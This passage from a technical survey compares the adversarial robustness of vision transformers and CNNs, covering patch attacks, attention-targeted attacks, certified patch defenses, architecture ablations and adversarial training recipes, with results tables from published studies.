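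Among undefended models, too, the hypothesis explains less than its supporters suggest. The original ViT-B/16 and the version trained with SAM both average their tokens through softmax, yet Shao and colleagues measured robust accuracies of 39.8% and 59.8%, respectively. If frequency accounts for that difference, the cause must be how training changed the networks rather than the averaging itself. Chen and colleagues did not train any transformers adversarially, so their results cannot show whether a difference in frequency between the families survives adversarial training. One could test this by attacking the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S with PGD confined to one frequency band at every step, allowing the same perturbation energy in each band.

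## Attacks on patches and on attention, 2021 to 2022

Most of the attacks described so far change every pixel slightly, but a patch attack changes only a small square of the image, where the attacker may set the pixels to any value, like a sticker on a road sign. The usual square is 16×16 pixels, which covers 0.5% of a 224×224 image and is exactly the size of one of the 196 cells that a ViT turns into tokens.

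In ResNet-50, such a square affects 121 of the 12,544 positions after the first layer, about 1%, and its influence then grows layer by layer. In a ViT, a square that fills one cell changes one token, and the attention weights determine how much that token affects the others at the first attention layer. If all 197 tokens have equal scores, each has a weight of 0.5%, so the altered token has little effect. If the altered token's score is 8 higher than the others, its weight becomes e⁸ / (e⁸ + 196), or 94%. An attacker who can raise the scores this way can influence every token from a single cell.

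### Natural and adversarial damage

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared undefended models, DeiT-S with ResNet-50 and the smaller DeiT-Ti with ResNet-18. They trained all four with DeiT's recipe. Clean accuracy was 79.9% for DeiT-S and 78.8% for ResNet-50. They tested each pair only on images that both models classified correctly. The fooling rate is the share of these images that a model misclassified after the patch perturbation.

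For natural damage, they applied noise, blur and other corruptions at the highest severity to randomly chosen cells. For adversarial damage, they optimized the pixels of one to four cells over 10,000 steps. The table gives fooling rates in percent.

| Damage | Cells changed | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | ResNet-18 | DeiT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 32 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Natural | 96 | 18.2 | 7.4 | 31.6 | 14.6 |
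| Natural | 196 (whole image) | 49.8 | 38.9 | 61.3 | 55.9 |
| Adversarial | 1 | 30.6 | 61.5 | 39.4 | 63.3 |
| Adversarial | 2 | 59.3 | 95.4 | 73.8 | 95.8 |
| Adversarial | 4 | 87.2 | 100 | 96.1 | 100 |

The transformers were more robust to natural damage but much less robust to adversarial damage. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention, which can give a blurred cell little weight but which an attacker can also redirect to a chosen cell. Their attention maps show this happening, but their gradient measurements are less striking. The largest gradient in the image lay inside the adversarial patch in 8.3% of cases for DeiT-S and 0.17% for ResNet-50, so even for DeiT-S it was usually outside the patch.

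Tests of other architectures support the explanation better. MLP-Mixer cuts the image into the same cells but has no attention, and one adversarial patch fooled it on 31.4% of images, about as often as ResNet-50. Swin, which limits attention to small windows, was as robust as the CNNs. This suggests that global attention, more than the division into cells, makes ViTs vulnerable. But other design choices can also have large effects. On CIFAR-10, a patch fooled a ResNet-18 with standardized weights on 51.3% of images. When Gu and colleagues also added group normalization, the rate rose to 71.1%, while clean accuracy stayed almost the same.

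The texture-patch attack of Bai and colleagues did not expose this weakness in DeiT-S, perhaps because it couldn't set each pixel freely.

As a remedy, Gu and colleagues divide the attention scores Z by a temperature T greater than one before softmax:

αᵢⱼ = exp(Zᵢⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(Zᵢₖ/T).

With T = 2, a lead of 8 in the example above shrinks to 4, and the altered token's weight falls from 94% to 22%. They report that this made ViTs more robust to patches and rarely lowered clean accuracy, but that Swin hardly benefited. Smoothing makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out, because an attacker can raise the score further.

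*PatchGuard* (2025), a study of anomaly detection, also argues that attention spread over many tokens is more robust than attention concentrated on a few. In its test on brain scans, a ViT was less vulnerable on images where its attention was more spread out. This is only a correlation, and the images may differ in other ways that affect robustness.

### Choosing a cell by its attention

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, use attention to decide which cell to attack. For each token j, they add up the attention that all tokens i give it across all heads h of the fifth layer:

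sⱼ = Σ aⱼ⁽ʰ'ⁱ⁾.

They attack the cell with the highest total, p, and maximize

J = cross-entropy + α · (attention to p, summed over all layers, heads and tokens),

with α = 0.002. The gradients of the two terms can conflict. When they do, the attack removes the part of the attention gradient that would lower the cross-entropy. This correction is essential. Simply adding the two terms left DeiT-B with 63.5% accuracy, compared with 22.1% when the attack used cross-entropy alone and 19.0% with the correction.

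The main tests used 2,500 ImageNet images and official undefended checkpoints. For ResNets, which have no attention weights, Fu and colleagues chose the cell with the largest average gradient. The table gives robust accuracy in percent when the attack chooses the cell in these ways but omits the attention term from the loss.

| Model | One cell | Two cells |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 12.7 | 2.6 |
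| DeiT-S | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 24.0 | 6.7 |
| DeiT-B | 22.1 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 22.6 | 7.4 |

The attention-based techniques contributed little to this result. Attacking a random cell reduced DeiT-S to 7.4%, only about a point above the result for the cell with the most attention. Most of the damage came from letting the attacker change every pixel of a cell without limit. For the largest pair of models, the gap between the families nearly vanished when the attacker changed one cell.

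Two variants of the attack show when the ranking reverses. One limits the number of changed pixels and the other limits how much each pixel may change. Again, the figures are robust accuracy in percent:

| Permitted change | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of pixels, all in one cell | 7.9 | 24.0 |
| 0.5% of pixels, in 8 cells | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.5% of pixels, in 32 cells | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.5% of pixels, anywhere | 3.6 | 0.2 |
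| One cell, up to 8/255 per pixel value | 66.8 | 51.2 |
| One cell, up to 32/255 | 45.8 | 35.2 |
| One cell, up to 128/255 | 14.5 | 24.6 |

DeiT-S did worse only when the perturbation was both large and concentrated. Fu and colleagues conclude that the perturbation's density and strength determine which family is more robust. This conclusion fits the early measurements at very small radii.

The result for small changes within one cell may depend on training, though. Gu and colleagues also limited their attack to 8/255, but found DeiT-S less robust than ResNet-50. The attack fooled DeiT-S on 4.1% of images and ResNet-50 on 2.9%. With a 32×32 square, the rates were 38.7% and 20.9%. Their ResNet-50 was trained with DeiT's heavy augmentation, whereas Fu and colleagues used the official checkpoint. This difference in training is a likely cause of the disagreement, but the two groups also chose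 positions differently, which may also have contributed.

### Attacking the scores before softmax

*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) argues that ordinary gradient attacks mostly fail to exploit the weakness in attention. Changing a token affects an attention layer's output through both the values being averaged and the weights of the average. In trained ViTs and DeiTs, the gradient through the weights was typically about one-twentieth the size of the gradient through the values.

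Softmax causes this. The slope of an attention weight a with respect to its own score is a(1 − a), which is 0.25 for a weight of 0.5 but only about 0.005 for a weight of 0.005. When a token receives little attention, the attacker therefore learns almost nothing from the gradient about what would happen if it received more. The attention term in Patch-Fool has the same problem because it uses the weights after softmax.

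Lovisotto and colleagues instead maximize the scores themselves. For one head, let B = QKᵀ/√d be the matrix of scores and i* the token under the adversarial patch. The loss is the average score that the n queries give its key:

L = (1/n) Σⱼ Bⱼ,ᵢ*.

The attack first rescales the queries and keys so that heads and layers are comparable, then combines their losses with a smooth maximum, which favours the heads and layers that are easiest to redirect. Another version counts only the class token's query. Both supplement the cross-entropy loss.

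In trained networks, queries often form one cluster and keys another, some distance away. Moving a single key towards the query cluster raises its score with all those queries at once, so one altered key can score highly with nearly every query.

The tests on classifiers used 1,000 ImageNet images and a 16×16 patch in the top left corner, optimized over 250 steps of PGD with momentum. The attack in the last column adds the loss for the class token. All figures are accuracy in percent for undefended models.

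| Model | Clean | Cross-entropy only | With attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 49.0 | – |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B, 384×384 images | 86.4 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-Ti | 69.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B, 384×384 images | 82.0 | 41.7 | 40.6 |

The new attention loss strengthened the attack most against ViT-B on larger images, where the patch covers only 0.17% of the input. Even when the attack used cross-entropy alone, every transformer was less robust than ResNet-50. For DeiT-B, adding only momentum to PGD lowered accuracy from 36.0% to 16.8%, a larger drop than adding the attention loss caused.

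Croce and Hein (2022) closed the remaining gap with a stronger standard attack. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, they reduced DeiT-B's accuracy to 0% with a patch in the same corner. They used AutoAttack's adaptive-step PGD with a margin loss, which compares the correct class's logit with the highest wrong one, and they didn't add an attention term. Gradients through softmax may be weak, but in this case an attacker doesn't need an attention-specific loss to overcome them.

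The attention loss made a larger difference for DETR, an object detector that runs a transformer on features from a ResNet. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a 64×64 patch, less than 0.64% of the image, near a corner and tried to make the detector miss objects. They tested the attack on 100 images using mean average precision, a standard measure of how accurately a detector finds and locates objects. With a ResNet-101, DETR's score fell from 54.4 to 31.8 under cross-entropy alone and to 2.1 when they added the attention loss. The attention loss alone also reduced it to about 2.1. With a ResNet-50, the score under the combined attack was 21.0.

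The evaluation excluded detections that mostly overlapped the patch, so the reported damage was to objects elsewhere in the image. The experiment included no purely convolutional detector, so it does not show whether one would have withstood a patch better. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), which proposes a defense for ViTs, still describes patch attacks as a way of increasing the attention that other tokens give the patch.

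### Where the attacker puts the patch

All these comparisons depend on the position of the patch. A patch aligned with a ViT's token grid gives the attacker full control of one token, while the same position has no special significance in a ResNet. Testing only aligned patches therefore favours the attacker against ViTs but not against ResNets.

Gu and colleagues measured part of this bias. When they placed the patch at random, usually across several cells, its fooling rate on DeiT-S fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. That was still higher than ResNet-50's 30.6% in the main test, but the gap shrank from 31 percentage points to 17.

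A finished patch was even more sensitive to alignment. Moving it one pixel reduced its fooling rate on DeiT-S to about 0.3%, while moving it 16 pixels, so that it exactly filled the next cell, reduced the rate to 8.4%. Nobody can align a real sticker with a camera's pixels this precisely. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) addressed this with a method for making patches that need no alignment.

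More recent work suggests that precise alignment is not always necessary. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested patches designed for convolutional object detectors on ViT classifiers and reported success rates from 40% to almost 100%. It left comparisons with random noise and ordinary patches to future work, so some of the errors may come simply from covering part of the image.

The patch's position in the image also matters, especially for CNNs. In tests by Lovisotto and colleagues, moving the patch from the corner to the centre lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 49.0% to 31.1%, while DeiT-B's changed little. Gu and colleagues found the same pattern even on photographs whose main object was in a corner, and suggest that central pixels influence more of a ResNet's units. Testing with the patch fixed in a corner therefore overstates a CNN's robustness to an attacker who can choose the position.

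Croce and Hein searched for the best position directly. For each image, they tried a 16×16 patch in all 196 aligned positions and in 169 positions where it covered a quarter of each of four neighbouring cells. After 20 optimization steps, they continued with the most promising fifth of the positions for another 480.

On undefended DeiT-S, both placements reduced accuracy to 0.0%, although the aligned patches produced a higher loss. XCiT-S is a transformer that computes attention between feature channels and uses convolutions to exchange information between neighbouring tokens. The patches across four cells, which cover several tokens, were slightly more effective against it, reducing accuracy to 4.9%, compared with 6.7% for aligned patches.

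The search over positions affected the comparison between families much more. The table shows accuracy under attack, in percent, as the choice of position became less restricted.

| Study | Position of the 16×16 patch | ResNet-50 | DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovisotto and colleagues | Top left corner | 49.0 | 13.1 (DeiT-B) |
| Lovisotto and colleagues | Centre | 31.1 | 11.7 (DeiT-B) |
| Fu and colleagues | Chosen by gradient or attention | 24.0 | 6.3 (DeiT-S) |
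| Croce and Hein | Best of 365 positions | 1.2 | 0.0 (DeiT-S) |

The attacks and checkpoints also differ between studies, so position does not account for the whole decline. But against the strongest attack, the undefended ResNet-50 was only about one point better than DeiT-S, and XCiT-S, at 4.1%, was better than both. The large gaps in the earlier studies show that a patch in a given place fools a DeiT more easily than a ResNet, but not that a ResNet can withstand an attacker who can search for a good place.

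### Patches against adversarially trained models

Adversarial training against small ℓ∞ changes also gives some protection against patches, even though the training includes no patch attacks. Fu and colleagues trained DeiT-Ti and ResNet-18 this way at 4/255. With one attacked cell, DeiT-Ti had 22.5% accuracy and ResNet-18 had 23.5%. With two cells, accuracy fell to 6.3% and 11.6%. ResNet-18 was more accurate in both cases, although its clean accuracy was six points lower.

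Croce and Hein got the opposite ranking for the adversarially trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 from Bai and colleagues. Under the worst of the 365 positions, accuracy was 21.4% for DeiT-S, 18.7% for XCiT-S and 14.5% for ResNet-50. Aligned patches were less effective than unaligned ones against DeiT-S (24.7% and 22.5% accuracy) but more effective against ResNet-50 (15.3% and 17.4%), for which the grid should not matter. These differences of about two points on 1,000 images may be partly due to chance.

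The two studies used models that differ in size and training, which could explain the reversal. The broader search probably also contributed, since choosing the patch's position helps an attacker most against networks that are vulnerable only in certain places. The greater vulnerability of undefended DeiTs to patches did not reliably extend to adversarially trained DeiTs.

### Certified defense with masked images

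Attention also reduces the computation needed for one kind of defense. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) used derandomized smoothing, an earlier method that classifies many masked copies of an image and takes a vote. Each copy shows only one vertical strip, 19 pixels wide in the paper's main ImageNet tests. There are 224 copies, one for each starting column, with strips wrapping around the edge.

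A patch m pixels wide can appear in at most

Δ = m + b − 1

copies, where b is the width of the strip. For a 32×32 patch, which covers 2% of the image, Δ is 32 + 19 − 1 = 50. At worst, the attacker moves 50 votes from the winning class to the runner-up and reduces the lead by 100. If 170 copies vote for one class and 54 for another, the lead of 116 is safe, and no 32×32 patch at any position can change the result. With 150 votes against 60, the lead of 90 is too small for a guarantee.

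ViTs have a practical advantage here because they can drop the tokens for masked areas, while a CNN has to process those areas too. A strip 19 pixels wide usually touches only two of the 14 columns of cells, so a ViT can process 28 tokens and discard the other 168. The remaining tokens keep their position embeddings, and accuracy hardly changes.

In the table, certified accuracy is the share of images that a model is guaranteed to classify correctly despite any 32×32 patch. The time is for 1,024 images.

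| Smoothed model | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.5 | 18.3 | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 63.5 | 31.6 | 14.0 |
| WideResNet-101-2 | 61.4 | 28.1 | 694.5 |
| ViT-B | 69.3 | 38.3 | 31.5 |
| ViT-B, every tenth strip | 68.3 | 36.9 | 3.2 |

The best earlier defense had a certified accuracy of 26.0% for this patch size. The fastest ViT-B in the table is about five times slower than an undefended ResNet-50, which takes 0.67 seconds for the same number of images.

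Salman and colleagues trained all these models further on masked images, so unfamiliarity with such images does not fully explain the ResNets' lower accuracy. However, the ViTs started from DeiT checkpoints and the ResNets from standard ones, and DeiT's use of CutMix may account for some of the ViTs' lead. The speedup from dropping tokens does not depend on which checkpoints were used.

Later certified defenses still often use ViTs. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) combines a ViT with the same vertical strips to certify that the correct label stays among a model's top few predictions. *MRCert* (2026) also builds on a ViT and cites ViTs' leading results in earlier defenses.

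The ViT's advantage depends on the method, though. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) compares methods that guarantee a warning if a patch changes the prediction. For 32×32 patches on ImageNet, three methods certified 64.9% of images with a ViT and 55.9% with a ResNet. Two others certified more images with the ResNet than with the ViT (57.8% versus 45.5%, and 73.6% versus 70.1%).

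Training can also greatly improve how well CNNs handle masked images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) used a defense that classifies copies of an image with different areas covered. With a normally trained ResNet-50, the defense certified 4.8% of traffic signs. After training on masked images, it certified 60.0%, while clean accuracy with the defense fell by 2.4 points. The study trained each model only once, but a 55-point gain is far too large to be chance. However, traffic signs are a much easier task than ImageNet.

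## Which parts of a transformer affect robustness, 2021 to 2026

Patch attacks exploit attention, but any other part of a ViT could also make it easier or harder to fool. Researchers study this with ablations, in which they change one part, retrain the network and attack it again. In *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021) ablated most parts of DeiT-Ti, the smallest DeiT, which has 5.7 million parameters. They attacked undefended models with FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, at a radius of one gray level (1/255).

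The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, or roughly the share of correctly classified images that the model still classified correctly under attack. All figures are in percent.

| Change to DeiT-Ti | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | 22.3 | 31 |
| Convolution added to the fully connected layers | 73.9 | 31.9 | 43 |
| Average of all tokens instead of a class token | 72.4 | 28.4 | 39 |
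| Eight attention heads instead of three | 73.9 | 25.2 | 34 |
| Last two blocks on a coarser grid | 74.8 | 24.3 | 32 |
| Four grid sizes, with 2, 2, 6 and 2 blocks | 76.4 | 17.5 | 23 |
| Attention only within local windows | 69.1 | 21.0 | 30 |
| No positional embedding | 68.3 | 15.8 | 23 |

The largest gain came from adding a depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately across neighbouring tokens, while keeping global attention. Mao and colleagues think the convolution helps because it lets neighbouring tokens exchange information without removing the long-range connections.

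Replacing the class token with average pooling raised robust accuracy by six points and hardly changed clean accuracy. Mao and colleagues attribute the gain to the pooling, which makes the output depend less on where an object is. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Benz and colleagues' suggestion that shift invariance makes CNNs easier to fool.

Mao and colleagues also conclude that local windows harm robustness, but this ablation barely supports that, since clean accuracy fell by three points and the ratio by less than one. In their tests, Swin-T, the smallest Swin, was less robust than DeiT-S, with 7.3% accuracy against 16.7% under five-step PGD at 1/255. However, Swin-T also uses four grid sizes with 2, 2, 6 and 2 blocks, and DeiT-Ti lost almost five points from that layout alone. The fine early grids may therefore explain more of Swin's weakness than the windows do.

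FGSM is a weak basis for comparing transformer designs. T2T-ViT-14 and DeiT-S had nearly the same accuracy under FGSM (40.9% and 40.7%), but under five-step PGD, T2T-ViT-14's accuracy fell to 11.4%, five points below DeiT-S's. T2T's way of forming tokens had looked beneficial in the FGSM ablation, where it raised DeiT-Ti's robust accuracy to 25.4%.

Mao and colleagues combined the helpful changes in a new model, the Robust Vision Transformer (RVT), whose small version has the same number of parameters as DeiT-S. Under PGD attacks, the small version had 26.2% accuracy, almost ten points more than DeiT-S, so the gain from combining the changes was not limited to FGSM attacks.

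The RVT study then tested two more techniques. One multiplies each attention score by a learned factor for that pair of positions, and the other randomly crops, flips or adds noise to individual patches during training. On the smallest RVT under FGSM, the learned factors gained at most 0.6 points over ordinary positional embeddings. The patch augmentation had a much larger effect, raising robust accuracy from about 35% to about 42%. The CNNs in the study varied just as much in robustness. Two versions of ResNet-50 with the same number of parameters kept 0.9% and 12.5% accuracy under PGD.

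### Attention between channels

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers*, proposed fully attentional networks (FANs), which apply attention not only between tokens but also between channels, the entries of each token. If Z holds the channels as rows and the n tokens as columns, the channel step computes

softmax( (W_Q Z)(W_K Z)ᵀ / √n ) · MLP(Z),

where MLP is the usual fully connected network. Channels that respond to the same parts of the image reinforce one another, and channels that match no others lose influence. A cheaper version simply multiplies each channel's values by weights between 0 and 1.

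Zhou and colleagues fed random noise into trained networks and found that it shrank more on its way through a small ViT than through ResNet-50. The ViT's tokens formed clusters at the same depths where the noise shrank. The researchers argue that attention groups tokens that belong together and filters out noise by averaging within each group.

On ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted photographs but involves no attacker, an undefended small ViT classified 58.0% of images correctly and an undefended ResNet-50 classified 52.1%. Both were trained with the DeiT recipe and had a clean accuracy of about 80%, and the ResNet's architecture had also been improved. Adding channel attention raised accuracy on the corrupted images to 61.7% for the ViT, from 55.4% to 59.4% for Swin-T, and from 59.1% to 60.8% for ConvNeXt-T, which has no self-attention. A version of channel attention that needs less computation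 raised the ViT's accuracy further, to 64.6%.

These results provide little evidence about adversarial robustness, which Zhou and colleagues describe as outside their scope. Averaging cancels random noise because the errors in different tokens point in different directions. But an attacker can choose a perturbation that pushes all the tokens in a group in the same direction, and averaging preserves that shift.

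### New formulas for attention

Two later proposals change how attention computes its scores, and both have results under PGD and AutoAttack. Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, start from the fact that a score is the product of three numbers: the length of the query, the length of the key and the cosine of the angle between them. A long key can therefore attract attention from many queries at once, even when it matches them poorly. QUEST scales every key to length one:

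A = softmax(Q K̄ᵀ),

where K̄ holds the scaled keys. Suppose a query of length 4 meets one key of length 1 with cosine 0.9 and another of length 3 with cosine 0.5. Without scaling, the products are 3.6 and 6.0, and the worse match wins. With QUEST they are 3.6 and 2.0. The query's length still determines how sharply attention concentrates on the best matches.

*Elliptical Attention* (2024) gives some entries of the queries and keys more weight than others. The attention scores become QMKᵀ/√d, where M is a diagonal matrix that the network computes from the value vectors in the current and previous layers.

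Govindarajan and colleagues compared both methods and their combination in undefended ViTs the size of DeiT-Ti. The attacks had a stated radius of 1/255, and the figures are accuracy in percent.

| Attention | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.50 | 43.65 | 26.57 |
| QUEST | 73.33 | 45.26 | 27.29 |
| Elliptical | 71.53 | 46.30 | 27.35 |
| Both | 72.48 | 47.25 | 28.54 |

QUEST raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.7 points, no more than it raised clean accuracy. The combination gained two points with no change in clean accuracy. In ViT-S, a larger model, QUEST raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 38.22% to 40.98% and clean accuracy by only 0.6 points.

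Elliptical attention did best by far under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, with 57.96% accuracy against 47.17% for standard attention. But this SPSA attack was too weak to show which model is more robust, because the standard model did better under it than under PGD even though the perturbation radius was 0.1, about 25 times as large as for PGD.

The PGD results are also surprisingly high. Mao and colleagues measured 6.2% accuracy for DeiT-Ti, which has almost the same clean accuracy, under only five steps at the same stated radius. The two groups may have applied the radius on different scales. Image classifiers usually divide pixel values by about 0.225 before the first layer. A limit of 1/255 applied after that step would allow a change of only about 0.23/255 in the original image. This would fit Shao and colleagues' finding that the public DeiT-S kept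 30.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.26/255. The comparison between kinds of attention remains valid either way, but it may concern much smaller perturbations than the stated radius suggests.

Researchers also disagree about what attention in a robust model should look like. Govindarajan and colleagues attribute QUEST's robustness to attention that covers all relevant parts of an object instead of a few. In *Inhibited Self-Attention*, van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026) make attention more selective by subtracting a second set of weights that are largest for the worst matches. They report better results on unusual images and less reliance on misleading cues. The two ideas are compatible if attention spreads over the object and avoids the background. However, accuracy on unusual images is not evidence of resistance to attacks. Elliptical attention, for example, helped against PGD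 but had a slightly higher error than DeiT on corrupted images in its original tests.

### Positional embeddings

Without positional embeddings, self-attention has no information about where a patch came from. Removing them from DeiT-Ti lowered robust accuracy under FGSM from 22.3% to 15.8%, more than the four-point drop in clean accuracy. Robust accuracy stayed between 21.5% and 22.3% whether Mao and colleagues used learned positions, fixed sine and cosine patterns, relative positions or an embedding computed from the image.

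Mannes (2026) offers an explanation based on the geometry of the tokens in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*. Mannes trained ViTs with 22 million parameters on 100 ImageNet classes and found that tokens from nearby patches had similar vectors, even in models without positional embeddings. Mannes then shuffled the patches of test images while keeping the positional embeddings in their usual order. The spatial pattern vanished in models without these embeddings, so it had come from the content of the patches, but part of it survived in models with them.

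This difference was associated with robustness to damaged images. Under extreme JPEG compression, models with learned or sinusoidal position embeddings lost about 43% of their clean accuracy. Rotary embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, reduced the loss to about 30%. Without position embeddings, the loss was about 66%. The loss was just as large in a model that had embeddings but saw its patches in a new random order at every training step, so the network needs embeddings that reliably indicate location. Blur produced smaller differences in the same order.

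Mannes tested only compression and blur and makes no claim about adversarial attacks. The explanation may also apply to attacks, since a network with information about each patch's position depends less on the patch's content, which is what an attacker alters. But the positional embedding is fixed, and an attacker who can compute gradients will look for whatever content the network still uses. The direct evidence on attacks is the FGSM result for one small undefended model.

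### Mixing tokens without attention

Replacing attention altogether is a more direct test of whether it matters. MLP-Mixer does so with small fully connected layers, whose weights are the same for every image. Among the undefended models that Benz and colleagues trained or obtained with ImageNet data alone, Mixers were more robust than ViTs under 20-step PGD at 0.5/255:

| Model | Robust accuracy (%) |
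|---|---|
| Mixer-L/16 | 19.6 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 18.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 12.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.1 |

In Tang and colleagues' tests, too, the Mixer was nearly as robust as the ViT. Attention is therefore not necessary for the advantage that undefended ViTs have over older CNNs at small perturbation radii.

Attacks without access to the model's gradients give less consistent results. The Boundary Attack uses only the predicted label and searches for the smallest change to the image that alters it. On 100 images, the changes it found had an average ℓ2 length of 1.97 for Mixer-B, 1.74 for ResNet-50 and 3.98 for a ViT-B with extra pretraining data. By this measure the Mixer was barely more robust than the ResNet, so part of its lead under PGD may be due to gradients that were unhelpful to the attack. But another attack, which estimates gradients from queries, succeeded on only 41%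 of images for Mixer-B, compared with 91% for the ViT and 94% for the ResNet.

Mixers did very badly against universal perturbations, single patterns that an attacker adds to every image. At 10/255, patterns made on any of the other models fooled both Mixers on more than 95% of images, while patterns made on CNNs fooled the ViTs on less than 14%. Benz and colleagues had no clear explanation. The result is odd because perturbations made on ResNet-50 for each image separately fooled Mixer-B on only 28.4%, even at the larger radius of 16/255. Either Mixers are unusually sensitive to universal patterns or they were somehow tested differently. Testing a random pattern of the same size would help show which explanation is right.

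A network that mixes tokens by average pooling would be an even simpler test, because pooling has no mixing weights to learn or manipulate. For adversarially trained models, the main comparison is with ConvNeXt, which uses depthwise convolution instead of attention.

### Massive activations

Some trained networks contain a few internal values, called massive activations, that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Researchers first studied them in language models. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) connects them to delayed robustness, in which a normally trained network becomes harder to attack long after its clean accuracy has levelled off.

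Their explanation concerns the points where a network's behaviour changes abruptly. A ReLU unit with weights w and bias b switches on or off where w·x + b = 0, and the distance from an input x to that boundary is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

For a unit with weights w = (0.6, 0.8) and bias b = 0, the input (1, 1) is 1.4 from the boundary, while (100, 1) is 60.8 away. The very large entry keeps the input far from the boundary, so a small perturbation is unlikely to move it across. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that a large enough entry keeps the input far from the boundary of every unit in a fully connected ReLU network with shortcuts, provided that the entry dominates the others and its weight in every unit is large enough.

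The proof does not cover attention or normalization. In a ViT, layer normalization rescales each token before the fully connected layers, so a huge entry can't push the input arbitrarily far from a boundary. A huge entry can still improve robustness, because the rescaling also shrinks perturbations of the other entries.

Fahradyan and colleagues trained small ViTs on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, without adversarial training. They tested the models with AutoAttack at a radius of 0.0025, about 0.64/255. Massive activations grew late in training, the number of nearby boundaries fell, and accuracy under attack rose. The same happened in a ResNet-18 without batch normalization, so massive activations do not distinguish transformers from CNNs.

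To test for a causal link, the researchers set the four largest activations of the smaller ViT to zero. The share of predictions that stayed the same under attack fell from 39.8% to 21.9%, compared with 38.8% when four random activations were zeroed. However, removing the largest activations also cut clean accuracy from 71.9% to 59.4%, so the network may have become easier to attack simply because it was damaged. The random activations are also a weak control because they were already small. Earlier work on language models found that replacing massive activations with their average value barely affects performance. Doing the same here would not establish a causal link either, because the average is also large and would keep the input away from the boundaries.

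In the larger ViT, the massive activations were in the class token. Mao and colleagues had found that DeiT-Ti became more robust without a class token, so a ViT evidently does not need large values there to resist small perturbations.

### Why small gains may disappear

All the ablations by Mao, Govindarajan, Fahradyan and their colleagues used undefended models and radii of at most about one gray level, apart from the SPSA test. A simple approximation shows why such gains may not matter at 4/255. Let the margin m be the correct class's logit minus the highest wrong one, and g its gradient with respect to the pixels. If the network is roughly linear near the image, an attacker needs a radius of about

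ε = m / Σ|gᵢ|.

An image with a margin of 5 and a gradient sum of 2,550 stays correctly classified up to a radius of 0.5/255. A part that makes every gradient 20% smaller raises this limit to 0.625/255, enough to change the ranking at a radius of 0.6/255. The same image would need gradients eight times smaller to stay correctly classified at 4/255. Adversarial training reduces the network's sensitivity directly, and may do so equally well without the new part.

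A part can also affect how well adversarial training works, as GELU did in Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50, and tests on undefended models cannot detect this effect. The patch augmentation that helped RVT might make adversarial training collapse, as heavy augmentation did with DeiT-S.

Stronger attacks could also reduce the reported gains in robustness. An attacker designs an adaptive attack using knowledge of the particular model. Against elliptical attention, the attack's gradient would have to include the image's effect on M, because treating M as fixed would give the wrong direction. AutoAttack is much stronger than FGSM, but it uses the same four attacks on every network. Swin-S looked robust under PGD but not under AutoAttack, so a reported gain can depend heavily on the attack even when the attack is not adapted to the model.

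Researchers have also changed parts of adversarially trained models. Bai and colleagues changed the activation function, and later studies compared ways of turning pixels into tokens and replaced attention with depthwise convolution. A comparable test of QUEST would train it and standard attention on the same adversarial examples at 4/255, tune both equally and repeat the training with several random seeds. QUEST's gain of two or three points in ViT-S is small enough that differences between training runs could matter.

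## Recipes for adversarially training transformers, 2021 to 2026

At the standard ImageNet radius of 4/255, a transformer needs adversarial training to be usefully robust. Researchers first adversarially trained transformers with the recipe they already used for normal training, which has hardly changed since DeiT. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) still trains its classifiers using AdamW with a weight decay of 0.05, along with RandAugment, MixUp, CutMix and random erasing, which blanks out a rectangle of the image.

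Bai and colleagues' DeiT-S collapsed when trained with this recipe. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) used it on XCiT-S12, a transformer with 26 million parameters that computes attention between channels. Training succeeded, but robust accuracy under AutoAttack was only 28.7%, almost seven points below that of Bai and colleagues' GELU ResNet-50. The ResNet was trained with light augmentation, so its training images were easier than XCiT-S12's.

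### Why the standard recipe fails

Bai and colleagues gave the best-supported explanation, which is that heavy augmentation and the attack together make the training images too hard. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that adversarial training already regularizes a network strongly, and that heavy augmentation uses up capacity without improving accuracy on new images.

Heavy augmentation also seems to weaken the attack used in training. To measure this, they compared the loss L after k steps of PGD with the loss after 200 steps:

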